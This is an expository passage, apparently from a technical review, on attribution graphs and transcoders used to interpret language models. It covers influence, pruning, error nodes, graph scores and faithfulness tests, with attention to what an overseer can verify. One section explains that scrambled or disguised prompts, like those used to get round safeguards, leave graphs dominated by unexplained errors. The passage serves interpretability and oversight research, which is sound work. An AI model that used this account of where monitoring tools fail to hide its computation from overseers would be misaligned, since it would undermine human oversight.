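where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of this activation adds to the target's preactivation. Tokens and errors have no activation to multiply by, so the weight of their edges is simply the amount they add.

The value of w includes the effect of every path from source to target that doesn't pass through another feature. The source's contribution can stay at its own position in the residual stream until it reaches the target, or attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, can carry it to another position. Each head multiplies the contribution by a fixed matrix and by the recorded strength of attention between the two positions. The target's encoder weights then determine how much the contribution affects the target's preactivation. One backward pass through the model, the operation that training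 uses to compute gradients, gives all the edges into a target.

The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation:

h(t) = Σ_s a(s) · w(s→t)

In the local model, the residual stream is a running total that starts from the token's embedding, and each MLP output added to it is a sum of feature contributions and an error. With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the model can only move these terms between token positions, scale them and add them together. A feature's preactivation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, so it splits into one amount for each source.

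If a Dallas feature has an activation of 6 and the weight from it to a Texas feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 6 × 0.5 = 3.0. If the Texas feature also receives 0.6 from the token "state", −0.5 from a feature for another state and 0.9 from an error node, its preactivation is 4.0. Because this exceeds the feature's threshold of 1, its activation is also 4.0.

In the original model, a change in the Dallas feature could also change which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the effects would no longer simply add up. Hanna and Ameisen describe the direct effects as exact conditional on the attention patterns and normalisation.

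Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". 18L gives the next token "DAG" a probability of 99%, so the graph needs only one output node. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these activate features that promote "DAG". One of the "DAG" features receives 0.065 from a feature for an A in second place, 0.040 from an error node and −0.153 from a feature for an "n" at the start of a word, so its largest input by magnitude is negative. The word "National" hardly affects the output in this graph, but the researchers suspect it matters mainly through attention patterns.

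### Influence in a small graph

An edge shows only a direct effect, but a node can also affect the output through other nodes. To measure the total effect, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of each edge weight. They then divide each value by the sum for all edges into the same target, so each target's inputs add up to 1. They reuse the letter A for the matrix of these shares, which has a row for each target and a column for each source.

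Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of every two-step path, since the strength of a path is the product of its edges. A third multiplication gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The series ends because edges only run forward through the model. Its sum is (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

A simple graph might have one output, one feature F, one token and two error nodes. The output gets 0.8 of its input from F and 0.2 from one error node. F gets 0.5 of its input from the token and 0.5 from the other error node.

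| Source | Direct share, A | Two-step path, A² | Influence on the output, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature F | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Error into the output | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Token | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error into F | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

No path has three steps, so A³ and all later terms are zero. All influence in the graph starts at the token and the two errors, and their influences add up to 1. F only passes on the influence it receives.

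Only 0.4 of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt, though the graph seems to explain 80% of the output if we count only direct edges. Feature F supplies 0.8 of the output's input, but half of F's own input is an error. The other 0.6 of the influence therefore starts in errors, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues use influences like these to score how complete a graph is.

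When a graph has several output nodes, a node's influence is averaged over them, with more weight given to more probable tokens. The calculation ignores signs, so influence measures the size of a node's effect but not its direction. In the "DAG" example, the feature that works against the output counts as a large influence. Two inputs that cancel each other out would also both count as large, even though removing both would change nothing.

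### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones, up to 80% of the total influence. They then recalculate the influences in the smaller graph and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

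In the small graph above, the influences total 1.8, which is more than 1 because influence that passes through F counts for both F and its source. Keeping 80% of this total therefore doesn't mean keeping 80% of the explanation. A threshold of 90% would keep F, the token and the error into F, which together have 1.6 of the 1.8, and remove the error into the output. The output would then appear to depend entirely on F. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they avoid this problem by counting the removed nodes as errors.

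They call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. The node threshold greatly affects the graph's size. For another made-up acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the standard 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. The circuit-tracer package uses the same 80% and 98% by default, so many researchers who use it probably see graphs cut at these thresholds without having chosen them.

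### Labels and supernodes

Up to this point, the features in the graph are identified only by number. A researcher labels a feature by looking at passages where it is active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to.

The easiest features to label are those close to the input or the output. One, labelled "digital", is active on "digital" and similar words such as "digitize". Another, labelled "say 'dag'", is active on various tokens, but "dag" comes next in every example, as in the Dutch Museum Mesdag or a coating called Aquadag. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. One is active on the first letter of various strings of capitals that don't seem to be acronyms, and it makes acronym-like letters less likely. The researchers found nothing else obvious in common among its examples and tentatively labelled it as suppressing acronyms.

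Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels unusually well for arithmetic, because they could run Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when working from example passages alone. They had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These are different steps in the calculation, and the first helps to produce the second. The researchers expect labels to be worse for less clear-cut subjects, such as the many kinds of feature involved in refusing a request. Nobody can list every case for these subjects, and they matter much more to an overseer than addition does.

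A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of which do similar things, so researchers merge related nodes into supernodes, which are the boxes in the published diagrams. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they become one supernode.

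Researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features. They may group them by the contexts in which they are active, their effects on the output or their connections, depending on "the facet which is important for the claim we are making". One box for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed, and they describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective".

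This flexibility makes it easier to produce a neat explanation, though in the Dallas experiments the researchers fixed their groups in advance. The diagrams also omit parts of the graph that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

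### Handing the labelling to a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that labelling and grouping can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. They gave the work to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which describes each feature using five example passages and the tokens the feature affects most, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

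Patel and colleagues compared automatic groupings of features with human ones on 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features. It was right 81.8% of the time for the human groups and 81.7% for automatic groups of similar size, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, it had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to the group, and was right 80.8% of the time for the automatic groups and 66.6% for the human ones. The second test may favour the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of description.

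These tests show whether a group has a recognisable theme, but not whether it corresponds to a real step in the model's computation. Patel and colleagues came closer to testing this with 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. Their method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features, so a human annotator couldn't have found them either. Suppressing the groups it did find lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

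The method ignores the edges between features and each feature's layer and position, all of which a human annotator uses. Other automatic methods use more than example passages. *ADAG* (2026) describes each group of features by the input tokens that affect it and the outputs it affects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

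Researchers can look at many more graphs when labelling takes little effort. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model pick out ten for a person to review. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, river features were active as the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. On arithmetic, however, the method's labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found.

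## How much of the model's computation the replacement captures

The local replacement model always gives the original model's answer, because researchers add back whatever the features miss. To find out how much the features capture, researchers use three measures that are easy to confuse:

- Reconstruction error compares the transcoder's estimate of each MLP output with the true output, while the original model runs as usual.
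- Output agreement compares the predictions of the two models when the replacement model runs on its own, without any corrections.
- Graph scores apply to the corrected model on one prompt. They measure how much of the influence in its attribution graph comes from features and tokens, and how much from error nodes.

A transcoder can do well on one of these and badly on another. None of them tests an explanation of attention.

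### Reconstruction error

Researchers usually normalise this error so that 0% means a perfect copy of the MLP outputs and 100% means doing no better than a fixed guess. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of about 11.5% for their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for 18L, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. The Haiku transcoder had three times as many features in total, but its error was still nearly twice as high. A more capable model probably does more computation in its MLP layers.

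If the 21.7% figure is a ratio of squared quantities, like the loss used in training, the typical error would be about 47% of the size of what the transcoder is trained to reproduce, since 0.47² is about 0.22. For 18L, the typical error would be about 34%.

The error is also an average over layers and a great deal of text, so an overseer can't tell from it where the transcoder fails. The transcoder might miss a little of everything, or copy common computations almost perfectly and miss rare ones altogether. An overseer also can't tell from the error whether the missing part matters. Some of what an MLP layer writes has little effect on the next token, and a transcoder could lose that part harmlessly. The training loss penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they would change the model's answer.

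### Running the replacement on its own

A stricter test is to remove the corrections and see whether the replacement model still predicts the same token as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the predictions matched on 50% of prompts with their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model. Per-layer transcoders matched less often, and agreement improved as the CLTs grew.

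The prompts came from the Pile, a public collection of text, with its books removed. The researchers sampled places in the text at random and, to leave out "boring" tokens, kept only those where 18L predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. In one prompt, students are paid to work in a lab over the "summer". In another, from a patent, an optical fibre is optically "coupled".

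Leaving out confident predictions probably lowers the measured agreement. When 18L gives its top two tokens 45% and 40%, a small error can make the replacement model choose differently, but when 18L gives one token 99%, the error has to be large. Ordinary text has many easy tokens, so agreement there is likely to be higher than 50%.

The test leaves out the mistakes of the original model, 18L, which probably raises the rate at which the replacement chooses the same token. Any substitute that predicts text well has a fair chance of matching 18L's correct answers, even if it works differently, but to match a wrong answer it has to make the same mistake. Mistakes are also something an overseer would particularly want to understand.

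In general, the replacement model could agree with the original on more or less than 50% of tokens. A rate of 50% is far better than chance, since the vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, but it is far below what an overseer would need to study the replacement model in place of the original. Even if the two agreed on 95% of tokens, and disagreements were independent, they would agree on a hundred tokens in a row less than 1% of the time.

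The replacement matched the original in about 50% of cases when tested on 18L. The paper's introduction gives this figure without naming the model, so readers could easily assume it applies to Haiku. The paper gives no corresponding figure for Haiku. Haiku's larger reconstruction error might suggest a lower match rate, but a larger error doesn't always come with a lower match rate.

### Completeness and replacement scores

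Most circuit tracing uses the corrected model, which is built to match the original model's output exactly, so Ameisen and colleagues score the graph itself in two ways.

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. For every feature and output in the graph, it takes the share of the input that comes from features or tokens and not from errors. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

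completeness = Σ_t I(t) · c(t) / Σ_t I(t)

Here c(t) is the share of node t's input that doesn't come from errors, and I(t) is the node's influence on the output. An output node has no influence on itself, so the researchers' pruning code and the calculation below both give it a weight equal to its probability.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

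In the small graph from the previous section, the output gets 0.8 of its input from feature F and 0.2 from an error. F gets 0.5 from a token and 0.5 from another error. If the single output has weight 1 and F has weight 0.8, then

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

The token has an influence of 0.4 on the output, and the two errors have 0.2 and 0.4, so

replacement = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.4

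The scores differ because completeness gives partial credit for a route that ends in an error, while the replacement score counts only routes that lead back to the prompt.

The difference is large in practice too. For one of their example graphs, in which 18L completes a phrase about patent examiners with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Substitute, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
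|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two replacements have almost the same completeness score, but with per-layer transcoders, nearly two-thirds of the influence on the output comes from reconstruction errors.

Path length probably explains much of this. If 80% of every node's input is explained, a two-step path back to the prompt avoids errors 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a four-step path only 41% of the time. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Some of the CLT's advantage may therefore come from having fewer steps where an error can enter. That is a real gain only if the original model also takes these shorter paths.

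Even when the score is high, an error can determine whether a feature is active. Suppose a feature needs a preactivation above 1 to be active. Other features contribute +10 and −9.5, and an error node contributes +1. The total is 1.5, so the feature is active. Without the error, the total would be 0.5 and the feature would be inactive. Yet the error supplies only 1 of the 20.5 units of input, ignoring signs, so 95% of the feature's input counts as explained. Errors like this could partly explain why a substitute can produce fairly complete graphs and still often output a different token than the original model does when the substitute runs alone.

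Full oversight requires an overseer to understand all relevant computation, and a score of 0.95 means that 5% of the input to the nodes that mattered on this prompt is unexplained. The score doesn't measure how dangerous the unexplained part is. A low score is more useful to an overseer than a high one because it shows that the graph can't be relied on. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to flag prompts on which their method performs poorly.

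### What pruning costs

Ameisen and colleagues also use the completeness score to measure how much explanation pruning loses. For the made-up acronym whose graph has 55 nodes at the default threshold, they give these scores, counting removed nodes as errors:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
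| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read and lowers completeness by 0.17. The researchers report that, across prompts, pruning usually lowers completeness by about 20%. That loss seems worth accepting for someone who wants to find the main steps behind an answer. It suits an overseer less well, because pruning removes nodes with little influence on this output, and a mechanism that matters only in rare circumstances may have little influence on ordinary outputs.

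Researchers can also get small graphs by training a transcoder with fewer active features, which leaves less to prune. A joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations compares this approach with pruning on GPT-2, a small and much older OpenAI model. It finds that combining the two works best, and advises training a transcoder with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. The best-scoring graphs of a readable size therefore come from replacement models that would be too complicated to read in full.

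### When errors fill the graph

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for help writing harmful software, using scrambled letters and odd capitalisation. The model recognises the request and refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal where the answer begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

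The model read the disguised request, but the transcoder failed to reproduce how it did so. This failure is expected given how transcoders are trained. Training favors features that reduce the average error over a huge amount of text, and scrambled words make up very little of that text. The penalty on active features also makes the transcoder less likely to represent an unusual meaning with many weakly relevant features. Haiku's CLT was trained on about 16 billion tokens, including text from the later stages of the model's own training, but no dataset contains every unusual input.

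People who want to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts, so the graphs are likely to be least complete on some of the inputs an overseer cares about most. Here the model rightly did not comply, but if it had, the same gap would have made it hard to find out why.

Large errors also occur on ordinary prompts. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues says that in many cases, error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for researchers to trace the important circuits, but it doesn't say how many. The models were small open ones, so the problem isn't limited to large models.

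As remedies, Ameisen and colleagues suggest training larger transcoders, or training them further on the kind of text a developer wants to study. Further training should help with known types of attack, since a developer can collect scrambled requests and add them to the training data. It helps less with inputs that nobody has thought of. They also suggest tracing back from the error nodes, which would show what led to the errors but leave the errors themselves unexplained.

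### When the measures disagree

Reconstruction error is the easiest of the three measures to train on, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for the others, which usually works. Lindsey and colleagues' joint report finds that transcoders with lower reconstruction error tend to have higher replacement scores on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But the report also describes two attempted improvements that helped on one measure and not on another.

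One attempt used skip connections, which add a linear route from an MLP layer's input to its estimated output, alongside the features. On GPT-2, per-layer transcoders with skip connections had lower reconstruction error but no better replacement scores. The researchers think the skip connections may carry forward errors from earlier layers, in which case some of the added accuracy comes from passing along material that nobody has explained.

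The other attempt trained the transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's when it ran alone. The researchers measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and is zero when they agree exactly. On GPT-2, the training reduced the divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, so the replacement model imitated GPT-2 better. However, its graphs were no more complete. Reconstruction error hardly changed, going from 22.6% to 23%, and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

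The researchers dropped the idea because of the lower replacement score. That was reasonable if the goal was better graphs with the corrections in place, but someone who wanted a substitute for the model might have kept the idea. The researchers also say a different balance between the two training goals might have worked better.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) distinguishes "reconstruction", how well a transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs, from "replacement", how well the substitute works as a whole, measured by KL divergence and agreement on the top token. The paper classes the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction. This makes sense because the score comes from a graph that still includes the errors, so it measures how large they are, not what would happen if they were removed.

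### Keeping the original neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also test whether transcoders are needed. In each MLP layer, they keep only the most active neurons for each token, usually between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units because the two tend to respond to different things.

On its own, this works badly. On Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the reconstruction error was above 100%, and the predictions were far from the original model's. This agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to adjust the combined output of the remaining neurons. With this addition, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, on this and other models. They were still worse than transcoders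 at reproducing the MLP outputs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture has no bearing on the model's behaviour. The result supports this, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the linear maps were trained partly to match the original model's predictions, while the transcoders were ready-made. Similar training greatly improved the GPT-2 transcoders in the joint report, so part of the neurons' lead may come from the training.

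The study's other main finding is that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if the pattern it responds to in the residual stream and the pattern it writes back are both nearly the same as one particular neuron's. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were usually a small part of the total but were active far more often than other features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of one transcoder's features and 64% of its feature activity. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one, which was just below 40%. They were much rarer in early layers.

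The remaining features depended heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same data for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random numbers that training started from. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 units if each neuron is counted twice. Making the transcoders larger added few matching features.

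An overseer can't use the number of features to measure how much of a model researchers have identified. A transcoder's million features don't necessarily correspond to a million things the model represents, since most of them may not reappear if someone trains the transcoder again. The features that do reappear are often copies of neurons, the units that transcoder features were meant to replace.

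Transcoders still make some things easier to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". On Gemma 3 4B, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never was. Neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations were harder to interpret. On a prompt asking to translate the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons with mixed meanings, while the transcoder had features specifically for red. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

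Nearly all of this evidence comes from per-layer transcoders on models with up to 27 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. The study looked only briefly at two small CLTs, which also contained many neuron features. The study doesn't show how many of the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku copy neurons, or how many would reappear if Anthropic trained the CLT again.

### Why the scores don't show a trend

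Draye and colleagues report the highest graph scores of any of these studies. In March 2026, they gave a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs trained with their CLT-Forge software on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. It would be natural to set these beside the 0.61 and 0.80 from a year earlier and conclude that the graphs now explain much more. The reconstruction errors tell a different story:

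| Model and substitute | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, CLT | 11.5% | 0.61 on one prompt | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2, per-layer with skip connections | 22.6% | 0.72 | Lindsey and colleagues' joint report |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs | 20–30% | about 0.8 | Draye and colleagues |

The substitute with the smallest reconstruction error has the lowest replacement score. This probably reflects differences between the studies, because within a single study, lower error usually goes with a higher score.

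The prompts are one such difference. Ameisen and colleagues tested their CLTs for 18L on text they had filtered to be fairly difficult, and the 0.61 comes from a single example. Draye and colleagues don't describe the prompts behind their averages. The one graph they show is for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', and it scores 0.77. A short, familiar phrase like this may need fewer steps than a passage from a patent, so there may be fewer places for errors to enter.

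The studies also use different models. Each normalises the error by its own model's MLP outputs, so 20% of GPT-2's outputs is not the same amount of computation as 20% of Haiku's. GPT-2 is far less capable than Haiku, so a high score on it is weak evidence that the method would do as well on a model that could cause serious harm.

A replacement can also score higher simply by using more active features. A graph that keeps every neuron has a replacement score of 1.0, as Shabalin and Piotrowski point out, but nobody could read it. A score is therefore informative only alongside the size of the graph, and it also depends on whether the researchers calculated it before or after pruning.

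Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the model and prompts stay the same. In these comparisons, CLTs give better graphs than per-layer transcoders, and adding features helps, though by less each time. Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a better score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to reducing reconstruction error.

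## Whether the graph shows the mechanism the model uses

A graph with no error nodes could still be wrong about how the model works. The completeness and replacement scores measure how much of the computation passes through features, but those features may produce the right MLP outputs by different steps than the model uses. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. An overseer needs it because an account with the wrong steps can fit all of the model's past behavior and still be wrong about what the model will do next.

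### The right outputs by different steps

Ameisen and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate faithfulness from accuracy. Even if a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced every MLP output in its training data with zero error, it might have learned a fundamentally different function, and so make large errors on inputs unlike that data. Similarly, a program that doubles a number and a program that squares it give the same results for 0 and 2 but different results for 3.

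Two programs can also produce the same output for every input and still work differently, as different sorting algorithms do. Chris Olah of Anthropic makes this comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), but he thinks transcoders have less freedom than it suggests, because they have to match the model layer by layer and not just at the end. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same contents in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program.

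This protection is weaker for a CLT, whose early features can write directly to the MLP outputs of later layers. The CLT can therefore match those layers' outputs without carrying out their steps. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other through the later layers. The CLT shortens this path by folding the repeated steps into early features, so its graph doesn't show the exchange.

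If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder's graph is unfaithful. Ameisen and colleagues can't be sure that it does, since their evidence for the exchange comes from another substitute for the model. Shorter graphs also have an advantage, because if a per-layer transcoder lacks one feature in a long chain, nobody can trace the path back past the gap.

### Why training can favour the wrong steps

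Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original model doesn't have. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, so −0.5 becomes 0.5. It uses two units for each number, one for positive values and one for negative, and a transcoder trained on random lists finds almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one list in the training data so that it made up 5% of the examples. The list had 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this list and produces all three 1s at once.

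Training favours the memorising feature because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. A graph for this list would make it look as if the model had memorised the list, when the model treats each number separately. The two mechanisms also respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original model lowers only the first output, but the memorising feature lowers its contribution to all three.

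Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, and language models memorise some of them. A memorising feature in a graph might therefore reflect the model's own memorisation or be an artefact of training the transcoder. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and a toy model can't show how often such artefacts occur in graphs of Claude.

The sparsity penalty also favors CLTs that skip steps, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. The penalty depends on the overall size of everything a feature writes. If a feature writes with strength 1 to one layer, that size is 1, and if it writes with strength 1 to two layers, the size is √2, or about 1.41. With an activation of 1 and c = 1, the penalty is 0.89λ for one feature that writes to both layers, since tanh(1.41) is about 0.89, but 1.52λ for two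 features that write to one layer each. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature also writes what a later layer's feature would otherwise write.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a network's outputs without following the network's steps. One example is a two-layer network built by hand, so its true steps are known. It takes four true-or-false inputs, *a* to *d*, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can't write to later layers, did learn the second step.

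A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs, but it may be impractical for most of what a language model does. The researchers also have some evidence from a real model, Gemma 2 2B, which they studied as it predicted "sell" in a standard software licence. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also work on other text. The CLT's graph had no such features and made the answer look purely memorised. Nobody knows the model's true steps, so the CLT could be right. But an overseer who wanted to know whether the model was reasoning or repeating memorised text would reach opposite conclusions from the two tools.

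### Perturbing the original model

A transcoder's accuracy can't settle these questions, so researchers change something inside the original model and check whether the consequences match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call their main method constrained patching. It works like this:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
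2. Choose a feature or group of features, a multiplier for its activation, and the last layer at which to apply the change, called the intervention layer.
3. Work out how much the change alters the feature's contribution to each MLP output up to that layer, and add the difference to the recorded outputs. If the activation is 6 and the multiplier is −1, the new activation is −6.
4. Hold the MLP outputs at these altered values up to the intervention layer, then let the later MLP layers respond normally. Keep the attention patterns as they were.
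5. Compare the other features and the model's output with those of the normal run.

The fourth step prevents double counting. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of the original model's computation in layer 3 is a response to layer 2. If researchers suppressed the feature in both layers and also let layer 3 respond to the change in layer 2, they would remove some of the feature's effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues have another method, iterative patching, which includes these responses by recalculating the features after each change. However, it relies on the transcoder to calculate the responses, and the transcoder's errors can build up.

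Some of the agreement in these experiments is guaranteed. If feature A activates feature B in a graph, the edge from A to B measures how much A adds to B's preactivation. Removing A's contribution while holding everything else fixed must lower that preactivation by the same amount, because both calculations use the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect on B comes "for free". It would appear even if the original model made no use of B.

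The effects on C and the word are informative because the original model's own MLP layers have to pass the change on. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the predicted effect can fail to appear if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm it, or if the indirect connection doesn't exist in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the earlier example, the weakening of the Texas features may have resulted partly from the test's design. The change from "Austin" to other state capitals was much better evidence.

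A model's output after an intervention can help show whether a graph describes its mechanism, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. The results support the separate paths but not such a precise account of how the model computes the last digit.

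### Why the interventions have to be so strong

Setting a feature to zero, the most natural test of whether the model needs it, often isn't enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal values. When they add a feature that wasn't active, they often need a much higher activation than usual for that feature.

The researchers suspect that their features can play the expected role and still capture only part of a mechanism. Suppose a model's representation of Texas has a strength of 100. The features they grouped together account for 60, and the rest lies in other features or the transcoder's errors. Setting the group to zero leaves 40, which may be enough for the model to answer "Austin". Reversing the group takes away another 60 and leaves −20. Constrained patching is also limited because it changes a feature's contributions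 only up to the intervention layer.

Groups also differ in size. In 18L's graph for the made-up acronym "DAG", the group that promotes an A in second place contains one feature, while the group for the initial D contains six. Reversing the A group hardly changed the output, but setting it to −5 times its normal value had a visible effect.

The need for strong interventions doesn't show that a graph is wrong. But as with the swap of Texas for California, a successful strong intervention is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily answers. Setting features to −5 times a normal value puts the model in a state it would probably never reach on ordinary text.

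### How often the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They set each feature in the graph to zero, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed. They applied each change over three layers, starting with the feature's own. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. This measure is 1 if two rankings are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Features with a large influence in the graph usually had a large effect in the original model, and the calculated influence and measured effect differed greatly for few pairs of features.

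This is good evidence that influence picks out connections worth investigating. But a correlation between rankings doesn't require the sizes of the effects to match, and this one ignores whether each effect was positive or negative. It probably also includes some pairs for which the design guarantees agreement, since the graph's influence combines direct and indirect effects.

Another test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change in both models and measured how the residual stream changed at each later layer. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Results for the largest CLT for 18L ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the kind of change and where it was made. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. This measure is usually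 defined so that a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1.

A similarity of 0.8 is far better than chance, because two random directions in a space with so many dimensions almost always have a similarity near zero. But the errors compound over later layers. The predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can become extremely inaccurate, perhaps because the local model keeps normalisation fixed. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction with similar accuracy. Their squared error was somewhat lower after one layer, but in the largest ones errors then built up slightly faster.

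Larger CLTs showed signs of being slightly less faithful in direction, and their errors in size were worse, which is a problem for anyone hoping to reach full oversight by adding features. But larger CLTs also reproduce the MLP outputs more accurately and leave less of each graph to error nodes, so an overseer who looked only at those scores would think the explanations were improving in every respect.

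Predicting an intervention's effects from the graph's edges alone introduces another source of error, because the intervention can switch features on or off and the edges describe only the features that were originally active. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* estimates the size of this error in a small artificial network without attention. Two layers after the intervention, about 95% of the prediction error remained even with the normalisation fixed, and the post attributes this remaining error to features crossing their thresholds.

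### What a successful intervention can show

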